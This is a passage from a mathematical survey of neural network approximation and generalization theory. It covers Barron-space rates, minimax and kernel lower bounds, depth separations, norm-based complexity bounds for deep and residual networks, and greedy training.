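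Barron's lemma still holds, with a smaller constant, for nearly orthogonal functions, so fixed features have a worst-case error of at least order $m^{-(2k+1)/(2d)}$. The argument for fitted neurons also uses weighted averages of the ripples, which all belong to the same class. These averages include $2^N$ functions whose mutual distances are at least of order $N^{-1/2}\cdot N^{-(2k+1)/(2d)}$. About $m\log m$ bits can specify a network with $m$ neurons and bounded weights to the required accuracy, so such networks cannot come close to all $2^N$ functions once $N$ is much larger than $m\log m$.

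Siegel and Xu also show that the best fixed features attain their lower bound. On this class, then, fitting the features reduces the error by a factor of exactly order $\sqrt m$ in every dimension from two upward. Barron found an advantage only from three variables on because he compared fixed features with the rate $m^{-1/2}$. Fitting the features also helps with two variables, where fixed features have an error of at least order $m^{-1/2}$ on Barron's class and step neurons reach $m^{-3/4}$.

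Siegel and Xu use the same ripples to show that no method with $m$ parameters can approximate the class at a faster rate than these networks if its parameters depend continuously on the target.

### The Fourier class inside the variation space

The lower bound from ripples on strips can also be used to see how much smaller the Fourier class is than the variation space. A lower bound built from waves alone, as Barron's was, has the exponent $\frac{k+1}{d}$, which is larger than $\frac{2k+1}{2d}$ by $\frac1{2d}$. Siegel and Xu show that the two classes do differ by this amount. Up to logarithmic factors, $N$ bits specify a function with a bounded Fourier norm of order $k+1$ to an accuracy of $N^{-1/2-(k+1)/d}$, but for the variation space the accuracy is only $N^{-1/2-(2k+1)/(2d)}$.

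If we set the constants to 1 and ignore logarithmic factors, specifying a function of ten variables to an accuracy of 0.01 takes about 2,200 bits for the Fourier class and 4,300 for the variation space of step neurons. In 100 variables, the variation space takes only nine percent more bits than the Fourier class. By this measure the two classes are nearly the same size in high dimensions, even though the Fourier class contains no step neurons.

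The Fourier class might therefore allow a faster rate than the variation space. For ReLU networks and Fourier norms of order 2, counting bits does not rule out an error of order $m^{-1/2-2/d}$, up to logarithms, but the best proved rate is $m^{-1/2-3/(2d)}$, the same as for the larger variation space. DeVore and colleagues describe the question as open for networks with one hidden layer.

### The best possible risk from noisy examples

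The lower bounds so far allow the network to depend on the whole target function. Parhi and Nowak, in *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, ask how well any method can do with $n$ noisy examples. The inputs are uniform on the unit ball, the noise is normal with variance $s^2$, and the target has a Radon norm of at most $C$. For every estimator, however complicated, some target in this class gives an expected squared error of at least order

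$$\Big(\frac n{s^2}\Big)^{-\frac{d+3}{2d+3}} .$$

This is a minimax lower bound, meaning a lower bound on the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can have. It follows from a theorem by Yang and Barron that links the risk to the metric entropy of the class. An estimator that always came within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the target could tell apart about $2^N$ functions that are at least a few multiples of $\varepsilon$ apart, which requires about $N$ bits of information. Two functions at distance $\varepsilon$ produce such similar data that $n$ examples supply only about $n\varepsilon^2/s^2$ bits. For ReLU networks, $N$ is of order $\varepsilon^{-2d/(d+3)}$, and setting the two amounts equal gives the exponent above.

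Weight decay attains this rate up to logarithmic factors. Parhi and Nowak prove that any function with Radon norm at most $C$ that minimizes the training error has an expected squared error of at most order

$$C^{\frac{2d}{2d+3}}\Big(\frac n{s^2}\Big)^{-\frac{d+3}{2d+3}}$$

at the training inputs, and that the same rate holds for new inputs once $n$ is large enough. Weight decay finds such a minimizer if the network is wide enough and includes a linear function, training reaches the exact minimum, and the strength of the weight decay suits $C$ and the data.

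The exponent falls from 4/5 for one variable toward 1/2 as $d$ grows, so the path-norm bound of order $n^{-1/2}$ is nearly the best possible in high dimensions. For 100 variables, no method can achieve an exponent above 0.507 over the whole class. The hidden constants depend on $d$ in an unknown way, so the theorem gives less information about the error at a given sample size than about the exponent.

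### Linear and kernel methods on the same class

A linear method predicts with a linear function of the labels, $\hat f(x)=\sum_i y_i\,g_i(x)$, where the functions $g_i$ can depend in any way on the training inputs but not on the labels. Kernel ridge regression, which penalizes the squared kernel norm, is linear if the strength of the penalty is fixed in advance. The predictions of a linear method lie in the span of the $g_i$, a space of dimension at most $n$ that does not depend on the labels. Barron's theorem on fixed features therefore applies with $m=n$, even when the labels have no noise, and its lower bound holds for every choice of kernel.

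With noise, Parhi and Nowak prove that the worst-case squared error of every linear method is at least of order

$$\Big(\frac n{s^2}\Big)^{-\frac3{d+3}} .$$

Their proof uses ridgelets, localized ridge-shaped waves that Emmanuel Candès developed, but balancing approximation error against noise gives the same exponent. Suppose a linear method uses $p$ features. Its squared approximation error is at least about $p^{-3/d}$, by Siegel and Xu's result for ReLU, and the noise in the $p$ fitted coefficients adds about $p/n$. These two errors are equal when $p=n^{d/(d+3)}$, where each is $n^{-3/(d+3)}$.

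| Variables | Exponent of the best method | Exponent limit for linear methods | Examples to halve the error, best method | Examples to halve the bound, linear methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 2.4 times | 2.5 times |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 3.4 times | 20 times |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 3.9 times | 22 billion times |

So networks do have an advantage over kernel methods on this class, at least when they reach the exact minimum. The advantage comes from functions that vary strongly in some places or directions and little in others. A linear method has to smooth everywhere by an amount it fixes before seeing the labels. Parhi and Nowak illustrate this with a one-variable function that oscillates rapidly in one region and slowly in another. A cubic smoothing spline, which is a kernel method, flattened the rapid part with strong smoothing and followed the noise in the slow part with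 weak smoothing. A ReLU network with weight decay fitted both parts.

They also compared networks with thin-plate splines, another kernel method, on functions of two variables. Both methods fitted a sum of three Gaussians well, but the network fitted a triangular wave that varies in only one direction better than the spline did. They compared the fits only by eye and adjusted the smoothing by hand for each method.

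The gap separates networks from linear methods, but not from all older methods. In one variable, ReLU networks with weight decay fit the same functions as locally adaptive splines, which date from the 1970s, and shrinkage of wavelet coefficients reaches the same rate. The advantage also depends on the target function. For the subclass of functions with $d+1$ square-integrable derivatives, the best rate is $n^{-(2d+2)/(3d+2)}$, which approaches $n^{-2/3}$ as $d$ grows. Classical methods can attain this rate.

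Parhi and Nowak conclude that analyses based on the neural tangent kernel, which replaces a network by its linear approximation around the starting weights, miss what networks do in practice. Their theorem does not show this for networks trained by gradient descent. E and colleagues cite work in which very wide networks with common starting weights did no better than the kernel method corresponding to those weights.

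### Why no single kernel is enough

No single kernel suits the whole class, but E and colleagues proved that the Barron space is the union of the kernel spaces for all distributions $\pi$ over the inner weights. If $f(x)=\int a(w)\max(0,w\cdot x)\,\pi(dw)$, where $w$ includes the bias and has size 1, the squared kernel norm is the smallest possible mean of $a(w)^2$. The mean of $|a(w)|$ never exceeds the root mean square, so every kernel space lies inside the Barron space. Conversely, the Barron norm for ReLU networks is the same whether defined with the mean of $|a(w)|$ or the root mean square, so every function in the Barron space has a finite kernel norm for some $\pi$.

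This $\pi$ depends on the function. If $\pi^*$ suits the target and the user has chosen $\pi_0$, each outer weight has to change by the ratio of the two densities, and the squared norm becomes

$$\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\Big[\Big(a^*(w)\,\frac{d\pi^*}{d\pi_0}(w)\Big)^2\Big].$$

For a single neuron $\max(0,w^*\cdot x)$, $\pi^*$ puts all its probability on $w^*$, but a uniform $\pi_0$ gives $w^*$ probability zero, so the ratio of their densities does not exist. The neuron therefore has an infinite norm in the uniform kernel space, although its Barron norm is 1.

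Spreading the neuron over nearby directions makes the norm finite but still very large. In 100 variables, the directions within 30 degrees of $w^*$ make up a fraction $q\approx7\times10^{-32}$ of all directions. Weighting them equally requires a density ratio of $1/q$, so the norm is $\sqrt{q\cdot(1/q)^2}=1/\sqrt q$, or about $4\times10^{15}$. A risk bound of the form $\|f\|/\sqrt n$ then falls below 1 only after more than $10^{31}$ examples, and the fitted function is still a blurred version of the neuron.

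A kernel built around $w^*$ would learn this neuron easily, but the user would have to know $w^*$ first. Liu and colleagues cite several proofs that, when the direction is unknown, kernel methods need on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d}$ examples to approximate one ReLU neuron to accuracy $\varepsilon$. The simulation by E and colleagues is consistent with this.

### Accuracy at every input

A small network may approximate a function well even though no algorithm can find that network from a reasonable number of samples. In *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) consider classes of functions that networks approximate at a given rate in the number of parameters. They prove that no algorithm that sees only a function's values at sample points can reach the same rate in the number of samples. The result covers deterministic and randomized algorithms,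 including stochastic gradient descent, and also holds for the simpler task of computing the function's integral.

*Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) describes the gap with two exponents. The parametric rate $\alpha$ is how fast the error falls with the number of parameters, and $\beta_*$ is the fastest it can fall with the number of samples. For classes of functions defined by how well networks approximate them, $\beta_*$ is smaller than $\alpha$, although one might expect them to be equal because $n$ samples should be about enough to determine $n$ parameters. The paper also treats neural operators, which are networks that take whole functions as inputs.

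Such a gap can arise with a single ReLU neuron. On the unit ball in 100 variables, the function $a\max(0,u\cdot x-0.9)$ with $|u|=1$ is zero except on a small cap around $u$, where it rises to $0.1a$. If no sample lies in the cap, the sampled values are all zero, as they would be for the function's negative or for the zero function. Whatever the algorithm returns, its error is at least $0.1a$ at some input for one of these three functions. At least 400 billion such caps fit into the ball without overlapping, so guaranteeing a smaller error at every input takes at least 400 billion samples.

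With $a=1$, the neuron has a path norm of 1, so limiting the norm does not ensure uniform accuracy. It does control the mean squared error. For inputs spread uniformly over the ball, the neuron with $a=1$ has a root mean square of about $4\times10^{-22}$, so missing it has almost no effect on the average error. If $a$ can be as large as $10^{22}$, the neuron's root mean square exceeds 1, but a sample of any practical size would almost certainly miss its cap. The risk bounds based on the path norm exclude this case because their estimation error grows with the norm.

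A small average error is enough for a classifier whose inputs come from the same distribution as its training examples. Numerical analysts who use a network to solve a differential equation often want a small error at every point, and for that goal the theory's dimension-free rates hold for approximation but not for learning from samples.

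## Theorems for deep networks and the norms of their weight matrices

A function can have an enormous Barron norm and still be a short composition of functions with small norms. The tent function $T(t)=1-|2t-1|$ rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the unit interval and falls back to 0 on the second. Two ReLU neurons produce it, as $1-2\max(0,t-\tfrac12)-2\max(0,\tfrac12-t)$, with a path norm of 4, ignoring biases. Each further application of $T$ doubles the number of peaks and the steepness of the slopes, so after ten applications the graph has 512 peaks, slopes of $\pm1{,}024$ and 1,023 kinks. A one-hidden-layer network needs one neuron for each kink and a path norm of about 2.1 million, the sum of the absolute changes in slope, whereas a network with ten hidden layers of two neurons each can compute the same function with 20 neurons.

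Depth can save many neurons while hardly reducing the size of the weights. If we multiply the weights along each path through the deep network and add up the products, we get $4^{10}$, or about one million, which is half the figure for one hidden layer.

### How errors add up in a composition

Lee and colleagues extended Barron's theorem to compositions $f=f_k\circ\dots\circ f_1$. Stage $i$ returns $p_i$ numbers, each of them a function with Fourier moment at most $C_i$, and its slope never exceeds 1. Then a network with $k$ hidden layers approximates $f$ with a root mean square error of order $k\varepsilon$, where $4C_i^2p_i/\varepsilon^2$ neurons serve each output of stage $i$. (The theorem's wording gives this number for a whole layer, but the proof uses it for every output.)

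The proof goes stage by stage. Let $F$ be the exact composition of the first $k-1$ stages, $G$ the network that approximates it, and $g_k$ a one-hidden-layer network for the last stage. Then

$$f_k(F)-g_k(G)=\big[f_k(F)-f_k(G)\big]+\big[f_k(G)-g_k(G)\big].$$

Since $f_k$ has slope at most 1, the first bracket is no larger than the error of the earlier stages. The second bracket is the error that stage $k$ adds, which is at most $\varepsilon$ by Barron's theorem. The inputs of $g_k$ are the outputs of $G$, whose distribution isn't known in advance, so the proof relies on Barron's bound holding for every distribution $\mu$. The total error is therefore at most $k\varepsilon$. If each stage had slope 2, it could double the error from the earlier stages, and the bound for ten stages would be $1{,}023\,\varepsilon$ instead of $10\,\varepsilon$.

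An approximate stage can also send points outside the region where the next stage has a moderate Fourier moment. Lee and colleagues therefore require the moment bound on a region enlarged by a distance $s$, and use Markov's inequality to show that few inputs land outside it. With three stages, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $s=1$, at most 0.05 percent do, but the error on them can be large. Suppose every $C_i$ is 1, every stage has one output and the final values span an interval of length 1. With 40,000 neurons per layer, including those inputs then raises the error bound from 0.03 to 0.095.

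### A radial function made simple by two stages

Lee and colleagues use a bump on a thin spherical shell, $f(x)=b(|x|)$, with radius of order $\sqrt d$ and thickness of order $1/\sqrt d$. The function is the composition of $x\mapsto|x|^2$ followed by $y\mapsto b(\sqrt y)$. On a ball with radius of order $d$, both stages have Fourier moments of order at most $d^4$, but for any $c>1$, one can choose the shell so that the Fourier moment of $f$ is at least $c^d$. The first stage serves the same purpose as the squares $x_j^2$ that Barron added to the inputs by hand.

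To cover every extension $F$ of $f$ beyond the ball, Lee and colleagues multiply the gradient by a window function $g$ that is zero outside the ball, so that $(\nabla F)g=(\nabla f)g$ whatever the extension. The Fourier transform of a product is a convolution, and the integral of its absolute value is at most the product of the two separate integrals. On a ball of radius $r$ this gives

$$C_{f,B}\ge r\,\frac{\int|\widehat{(\nabla f)g}(\omega)|\,d\omega}{\int|\hat g(\omega)|\,d\omega},$$

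and the right side involves only the values of $f$ on the ball.

A function with an exponentially large Fourier moment may still be easy for a shallow network to approximate. A single ReLU neuron, for example, has an infinite moment. Lee and colleagues cite other results that do show limits of shallow networks. Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir constructed a radial function that networks with two hidden layers approximate well but that networks with one hidden layer need exponentially many neurons to approximate. Amit Daniely proved a similar separation for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. The direct theorem for Barron space applies on the sphere because the sphere is bounded, so a function that needs exponentially many neurons for a fixed accuracy there must have an exponentially large Barron norm.

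Lee and colleagues left open whether compositions of $k+1$ stages are richer than compositions of $k$ stages in general.

### Depth and rough functions

Barron's 1993 theorem needs a finite first moment. Liao, Ming and Yu (2025), in *Sharp Uniform Approximation for Spectral Barron Functions by Deep Neural Networks*, consider moments $\int\|\omega\|_1^s|\tilde f(\omega)|\,d\omega$ with small $s$, which can be finite for rougher functions. For ReLU networks with $H$ hidden layers of $m$ neurons each and $0<sH\le\frac12$, they prove a root mean square error of at most a universal constant times the moment times $m^{-sH}$. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent, so the rate is the best possible. When $s=0.1$, halving the error takes 1,024 times as many neurons with one hidden layer, but four times as many per layer with five hidden layers.

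The gain comes from folding, as with the tents. A network with one hidden layer needs neurons in proportion to the frequency of the wave it computes. But if one layer computes a row of $n_1$ tents and the next applies a wave with $n_2$ oscillations to the result, the output has $2n_1n_2$ oscillations. Because frequencies multiply from layer to layer, a network with $H$ hidden layers needs only about $8k^{1/H}$ neurons per layer to compute a wave of frequency $k$. For $k$ equal to one million, this means 8 million neurons with one hidden layer, 800 per layer with three and 80 per layer with six. The rest of the proof samples waves at random, as Barron's did.

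The theorem of Liao and colleagues puts no limit on the weights, and a steep wave needs large ones at any depth.

### Products of matrix norms

Write a deep ReLU network with $L$ weight matrices as

$$f(x)=W_L\,\sigma\big(W_{L-1}\,\sigma(\cdots\sigma(W_1x))\big),$$

where a constant input takes care of the biases in the first layer. The matrix spectral norm $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which $W$ stretches a vector. Applying ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so the slope of the network is at most the product $\|W_1\|\cdots\|W_L\|$. Ten layers of matrix spectral norm 2 allow a slope of $2^{10}=1{,}024$. Raising each norm by ten percent multiplies the product by 2.6.

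The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is never smaller than $\|W\|$ and can be much larger. For the 100 by 100 identity matrix, the two norms are 10 and 1. Weight decay penalizes the sum $S$ of the squared Frobenius norms, and for a deep ReLU network this amounts to penalizing the product of the norms. Neyshabur and colleagues show that the $L$ layers can be rescaled to have equal norm without changing the function, and the product is then $(S/L)^{L/2}$. With ten layers, doubling $S$ multiplies the product by 32.

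For inputs of length at most $r$, Neyshabur and colleagues bound the Rademacher complexity of networks with limited Frobenius norms by order

$$2^{L-1}\,\frac{r}{\sqrt n}\,\prod_{l=1}^L\|W_l\|_F .$$

The width does not appear in the bound, but the depth affects it in two ways. The product of the norms may grow exponentially with $L$, and the factor $2^{L-1}$ is there even when every norm is 1. This factor comes from removing one layer at a time. At each step the best network puts all its weight on the single most useful neuron in the layer below, which introduces the same factor of 2 that the absolute value introduced in the proof for one hidden layer.

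### The deep path norm

Neyshabur and colleagues also define the path norm for any depth. For each path from an input to the output, multiply the absolute values of the weights, then add up the products over all paths. With $|W|$ for the matrix of absolute values, the path norm is the sum of the entries of $|W_L|\cdots|W_1|$. For inputs in $[-1,1]^d$ and path norm at most $Q$, they prove

$$\mathrm{Rad}\le 2^{L-1}\cdot 2Q\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2d)}{n}} .$$

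On 60,000 images of 784 pixels, this is about $0.044\,Q$ for two weight matrices and $11\,Q$ for ten. The bound for ten matrices is therefore informative only for path norms below 0.09.

A path-norm penalty also does not favor networks in which several neurons share a feature, though many people regard such sharing as the point of depth. Suppose ten neurons in an upper layer all use the same neuron below. Replacing that neuron with ten copies, one for each user, changes neither the function nor the path norm. Neyshabur and colleagues prove that every function reaches its smallest path norm on a tree, in which each hidden neuron feeds only one other neuron.

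For activations with $\sigma(-z)=-\sigma(z)$, such as $\tanh$, they could remove the exponential factor. For ReLU, they showed that a layer-by-layer argument cannot keep the complexity constant. In an example with three data points, averaging functions and their negatives and then applying ReLU raises the complexity by one twelfth. That is far less than a doubling, so the factor $2^{L-1}$ could still have been an artifact of the proof.

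### Removing the exponential factor

A network that computes one ReLU neuron and then passes the result through a chain of single neurons with positive weights computes $\max(0,w\cdot x)$ for some $w$, however long the chain is. Its complexity depends only on the product of the norms. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, argue that a satisfactory bound should likewise depend only on this product, whatever the network's depth.

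They reduced $2^{L-1}$ to order $\sqrt L$ by removing the layers inside a logarithm. Let $M$ be the product of the Frobenius norms and $s_i$ the random signs. For any $\lambda>0$,

$$n\,\mathrm{Rad}\le\frac1\lambda\ln\,\mathbb E\,\sup_f e^{\lambda\sum_is_if(x_i)}\le\frac1\lambda\ln\Big(2^L\,\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda M|\sum_is_ix_i|}\Big).$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality. Each layer still costs a factor of 2, but the logarithm turns $2^L$ into $L\ln2$. The length $|\sum_is_ix_i|$ averages at most $r\sqrt n$ and rarely exceeds its average by much, so the right side is at most

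$$\frac{L\ln2}{\lambda}+Mr\sqrt n+\frac{\lambda M^2r^2n}{2}.$$

Choosing the best $\lambda$ and dividing by $n$ gives

$$\mathrm{Rad}\le\frac{Mr}{\sqrt n}\Big(1+\sqrt{2L\ln2}\Big).$$

For ten layers, the factor in brackets is 4.7, compared with 512 in the older bound. If all Frobenius norms and $r$ are 1 and there are 60,000 examples, the older bound is 2.1, which is vacuous, and the newer one is 0.019.

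Golowich and colleagues also proved a bound that does not depend on depth, though it decreases more slowly with $n$. Suppose the product of the matrix spectral norms is at least $\Gamma$. Each ratio $\|W_l\|_F/\|W_l\|$ is at least 1, and the product of these ratios is at most $M/\Gamma$. In a very deep network, some early layer must therefore have a ratio close to 1, so it passes on little more than a single number. The layers after it compute nearly a function of one variable, and such functions have low complexity. The resulting bound is of order $Mr\sqrt{\ln(M/\Gamma)}\,/\,n^{1/4}$, up to logarithms. With 60,000 examples and $\ln(M/\Gamma)=1$, it is smaller than the $\sqrt L$ bound only for networks with more than about 245 layers.

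*On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (2023) refines this bound. The new bound is never worse than the $\sqrt L$ version, and it does not depend explicitly on depth unless the two matrix norms are nearly equal in almost all of the early layers.

### Matrix spectral norms and margins

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, use the product of matrix spectral norms with a correction factor,

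$$R=\Big(\prod_{l=1}^L\|W_l\|\Big)\Big(\sum_{l=1}^L\Big(\frac{\|W_l-M_l\|_{\rm rows}}{\|W_l\|}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_{\rm rows}$ is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the rows, and the $M_l$ are reference matrices fixed before training, often zero. The margin of an example is now the output for the correct class minus the largest output for any other class. With high probability, the misclassification rate is at most the share of training examples with margin at most $\gamma$, plus a term of order $rR/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, up to logarithms. The number of classes does not appear in the bound.

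The exponent 2/3 comes from dividing a fixed error among the layers. The proof replaces each weight matrix by a member of a finite list, and Maurey's lemma shows that a short list is enough. An error made in layer $l$ is multiplied by at most the product of the spectral norms of the later layers' weight matrices. If layer $l$ contributes $e_l$ to the final error, the logarithm of its list's length is proportional to $c_l^2/e_l^2$, where $c_l$ is the ratio in the formula for $R$ times the product of all the matrix spectral norms. Minimizing the sum of $c_l^2/e_l^2$ for a fixed total $\sum_le_l=\varepsilon$ gives $e_l$ proportional to $c_l^{2/3}$ and a minimum of $(\sum_lc_l^{2/3})^3/\varepsilon^2$.

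The table compares the leading term of each bound on a network with 100 inputs and ten weight matrices, given 60,000 examples of length at most 1. The first nine matrices are multiples of the 100 by 100 identity matrix, and the last is a row of 100 equal entries. All ten spectral norms are 1 in one version of the network and 2 in the other. For the bound of Bartlett and colleagues, the table uses a margin of 1 and reference matrices of zero, and omits constants and logarithms.

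| Bound | Matrix spectral norms of 1 | Matrix spectral norms of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norms, Neyshabur and colleagues | $2.1\times10^9$ | $2.1\times10^{12}$ |
| Frobenius norms, Golowich and colleagues | $1.9\times10^7$ | $2.0\times10^{10}$ |
| Path norm, Neyshabur and colleagues | 96 | 99,000 |
| Bartlett and colleagues | 11 | 11,000 |

All of these bounds are vacuous, although the network is simple. The version with norms of 1 computes $0.1\sum_j\max(0,x_j)$, which is a one-hidden-layer network with path norm 10. The path-norm bound for one hidden layer gives 0.27 for this network. If the reference matrix $M_l$ is the identity for the first nine layers, those layers add nothing to the sum, and the entry of 11 drops to 0.004. Bartlett and colleagues suggest identity references for residual networks, whose layers often stay close to the identity. Golowich and colleagues point out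 that the correction factor is at least $L^{3/2}$ when all references are zero. With 60,000 examples, the bound therefore becomes vacuous at about 39 layers even if the product of the norms is 1.

Bounds of this kind must include the product of the norms. Golowich and colleagues prove that the networks with given limits on the Frobenius norms have a Rademacher complexity of at least a constant times $r/\sqrt n$ times the product of the limits. If the limits apply only to the matrix spectral norms, the complexity can be larger by the square root of the width, a factor of 100 for 10,000 neurons per layer. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) gives a bound that doesn't depend on width or depth and uses the Frobenius norm only for the first layer and matrix spectral norms for the others, but it grows exponentially with those norms. Golowich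 and colleagues call their assumption of a bounded product quite restrictive in practice. For fifty layers with a Frobenius norm of 2 each, the product is about $10^{15}$.

### Residual networks

None of these capacity bounds shows that a network with small norms can approximate a given target. E, Ma and Wang (2019), in *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Residual Networks*, combined the two sides for networks in which every layer adds a correction to its input:

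$$h_0=Vx,\qquad h_l=h_{l-1}+U_l\,\sigma(W_lh_{l-1}),\qquad f(x)=u\cdot h_L .$$

Here $L$ counts the blocks, and each block has $m$ neurons. A path through this network can pass through a block's neurons or skip the block. The weighted path norm counts a path that passes through $p$ neurons $3^p$ times:

$$\|\theta\|=\big\||u|^{\top}(I+3|U_L||W_L|)\cdots(I+3|U_1||W_1|)\,|V|\big\|_1 .$$

Networks with weighted path norm at most $Q$ have a Rademacher complexity of at most $3Q\sqrt{2\ln(2d)/n}$, at any depth and width. In the induction over layers, the absolute value of the earlier neurons' outputs contributes 2 to the factor of 3, and the linear part that skips those neurons contributes 1. The exponential factor has thus moved from the bound into the norm, where it affects only paths that go through many neurons. For ten blocks with one neuron each and $|U_l||W_l|=0.1$, the ordinary path norm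 is $1.1^{10}\approx2.6$ and the weighted one is $1.3^{10}\approx13.8$. If $|U_l||W_l|=1$, they are 1,024 and about a million.

For the approximation side, E, Ma and Wang start from a one-hidden-layer network with $Lm$ neurons and put $m$ of them into each block. Some channels carry the input forward unchanged, and one more channel adds up the output. Every path then goes through only one neuron, so the weighted path norm is three times the ordinary path norm of the shallow network. Minimizing the training error plus a penalty on this norm gives, with high probability, a risk of order

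$$\frac{\|f^*\|_{\mathcal B}^2}{Lm}+\|f^*\|_{\mathcal B}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2d)}{n}},$$

apart from a small term for the probability of failure. The rest of the proof follows the a priori argument for one hidden layer.

The constants are again large. For a target with Barron norm 1, 784 inputs and 60,000 examples, the bound is about 5, although the loss never exceeds 1. Always predicting 1/2 guarantees a loss of at most 0.25, and the bound falls to that level at about 25 million examples. A more basic limitation is that the target must lie in the ordinary Barron space. The theorem shows that a deep residual network with this penalty does about as well as a wide shallow one, but it gives no example where depth helps.

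E, Ma and Wang then used the same comparison network to convert other capacity bounds, including one by Barron and Klusowski (2018), into a priori bounds. To define their measure, Barron and Klusowski take the square root of the total weight of the paths through each neuron and add these roots over each layer. They then average the sums over the layers and multiply by the square root of the path norm $V$. The result lies between $V$ and $\sqrt m\,V$, and the capacity bound based on it grows only like $L^{3/2}$ with depth. The table gives the factor that multiplies $1/\sqrt n$ for ten layers of 100 neurons, omitting logarithms and constants.

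| Norm in the penalty | Factor | Value for $L=10$, $m=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted path norm | 1 | 1 |
| Barron and Klusowski's measure | $L^{3/2}\sqrt m$ | 316 |
| Ordinary path norm | $2^L$ | 1,024 |
| Measure of Bartlett and colleagues | $(Lm)^{3/2}$ | 31,623 |

The comparison depends on one particular way of stacking a shallow network, and a different deep network for the same target might have smaller norms. E, Ma and Wang expect that using a different network would not change how the factors depend on $L$ and $m$, but they do not prove this.

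### Flow-induced spaces

To find the functions that suit deep networks, E and colleagues, in their 2021 paper on the Barron space, let the depth of a residual network go to infinity. With each correction scaled by $1/L$, the layers turn into a continuous flow,

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=\mathbb E_{\rho_t}\big[U\sigma(Wz)\big],\qquad 0\le t\le1,$$

which starts from the input, padded with zeros, and ends with the output $\alpha\cdot z(1)$. The distribution $\rho_t$ describes the weights at depth $t$, much as $\rho$ described the neurons in the Barron norm. The flow-induced norm follows from a second equation, $dN/dt=\mathbb E_{\rho_t}[|U||W|]\,N$, where $N$ starts as a vector of ones. It is the smallest value of $|\alpha|\cdot N(1)$ over all flows that produce $f$. With a single channel and a constant weight $c$, $N(1)$ is $e^c$, the limit of the path-norm product $(1+c/L)^L$.

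Every function in the Barron space has a finite norm of this type. If $g$ and $h$ are Barron functions, the norm of the composition $h \circ g$ is at most $(\|h\|_{\mathcal B}+1)(\|g\|_{\mathcal B}+1)$. E and colleagues apply this bound to the example of Lee and colleagues and show that its flow-induced norm grows only polynomially with $d$, although its Fourier moment grows exponentially. This partly answers a question that Neyshabur and colleagues left open in 2015, whether greater depth can keep lowering the norm a function requires.

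There are direct and inverse theorems for these spaces, but they are weaker than those for one hidden layer. The direct theorem gives a squared error of $\|f\|^2/L^{1-\delta}$ for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and only once the depth exceeds a constant times

$$\big(m^4D^6\|f\|^5(\|f\|+D)^2\big)^{3/\delta},$$

where $D$ is the number of channels. For $D=12$, $m=1$, a norm of 1 and $\delta=\frac12$, this is about $10^{52}$ layers with the constant set to 1. The inverse theorem assumes that all the individual weights stay below a fixed limit, which the theorem for one hidden layer does not need.

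The theorems also use different norms. The direct theorem adds a condition on how fast $\rho_t$ changes with depth and measures $|U||W|$ by its root mean square. The inverse theorem uses the plain norm. The bound on Rademacher complexity requires a third version, with a factor of 2 in the equation for $N$. With a single channel, this factor roughly squares the norm, so 100 becomes about 10,000. E and colleagues could not determine how the two norms are related in general. For one hidden layer, by contrast, all three theorems use the Barron norm. Later results do not provide an equivalent for deep networks, because the 2023 capacity bounds do not cover approximation and the theorem of Liao and colleagues does not account for the size of the weights.

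## Analyses of training and whether small-norm networks can be found

The approximation theorems show that a small, accurate network exists, and the risk bounds apply to a network that minimizes a penalized training error. Neither provides a procedure that provably finds such a network in a reasonable time, as Barron acknowledged in 1993.

### One neuron at a time

Barron refined Jones's greedy construction, which adds one function per step, and applied it to neurons. Let $f$ be a limit of averages of functions $g$ from a set $G$, where $\|g\|\le b$. Given a network $f_{m-1}$, the next one is

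$$f_m=\alpha f_{m-1}+(1-\alpha)\,g,$$

where one chooses $g$ in $G$ and $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 to make the new error nearly as small as possible. The earlier neurons keep their inner weights, and their outer weights all shrink by the factor $\alpha$.

Write $e_m=\|f_m-f\|^2$ and $B=b^2-\|f\|^2$. Then

$$e_m=\alpha^2e_{m-1}+(1-\alpha)^2\|g-f\|^2+2\alpha(1-\alpha)\langle f_{m-1}-f,\,g-f\rangle .$$

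Suppose one draws $g$ at random with the probabilities that make up $f$. The last term then averages zero, and $\|g-f\|^2$ averages at most $B$. The best $g$ does at least as well as the average, so $e_m\le\alpha^2e_{m-1}+(1-\alpha)^2B$. Setting $\alpha=B/(B+e_{m-1})$ gives

$$\frac1{e_m}\ge\frac1{e_{m-1}}+\frac1B .$$

Each neuron raises the reciprocal of the error by at least $1/B$, so $e_m\le B/m$, the same bound that random sampling gives. The choice at step $m$ only has to bring the error within order $1/m^2$ of the smallest possible value.

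Each step searches only over the weights of the new neuron, but even this smaller search can get stuck. Suppose the earlier neurons have already fitted the slow wave in $\cos(x)+0.1\cos(30x)$ on the interval from $-1$ to 1, so only the ripple remains. The inner product of a new downward step with the ripple varies with the step's position $t$ like $\sin(30t)$, which has ten peaks on this interval. They are equally high, so the search can stop at any of them without loss. With many input variables, the remaining error mixes waves from many directions, the peaks differ in height, and a search that climbs from a random start can end on a low one. In a 2016 talk abstract, *Computationally feasible greedy algorithms for neural nets*, Barron still described guarantees for this search as a challenge.

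### What hardness results rule out

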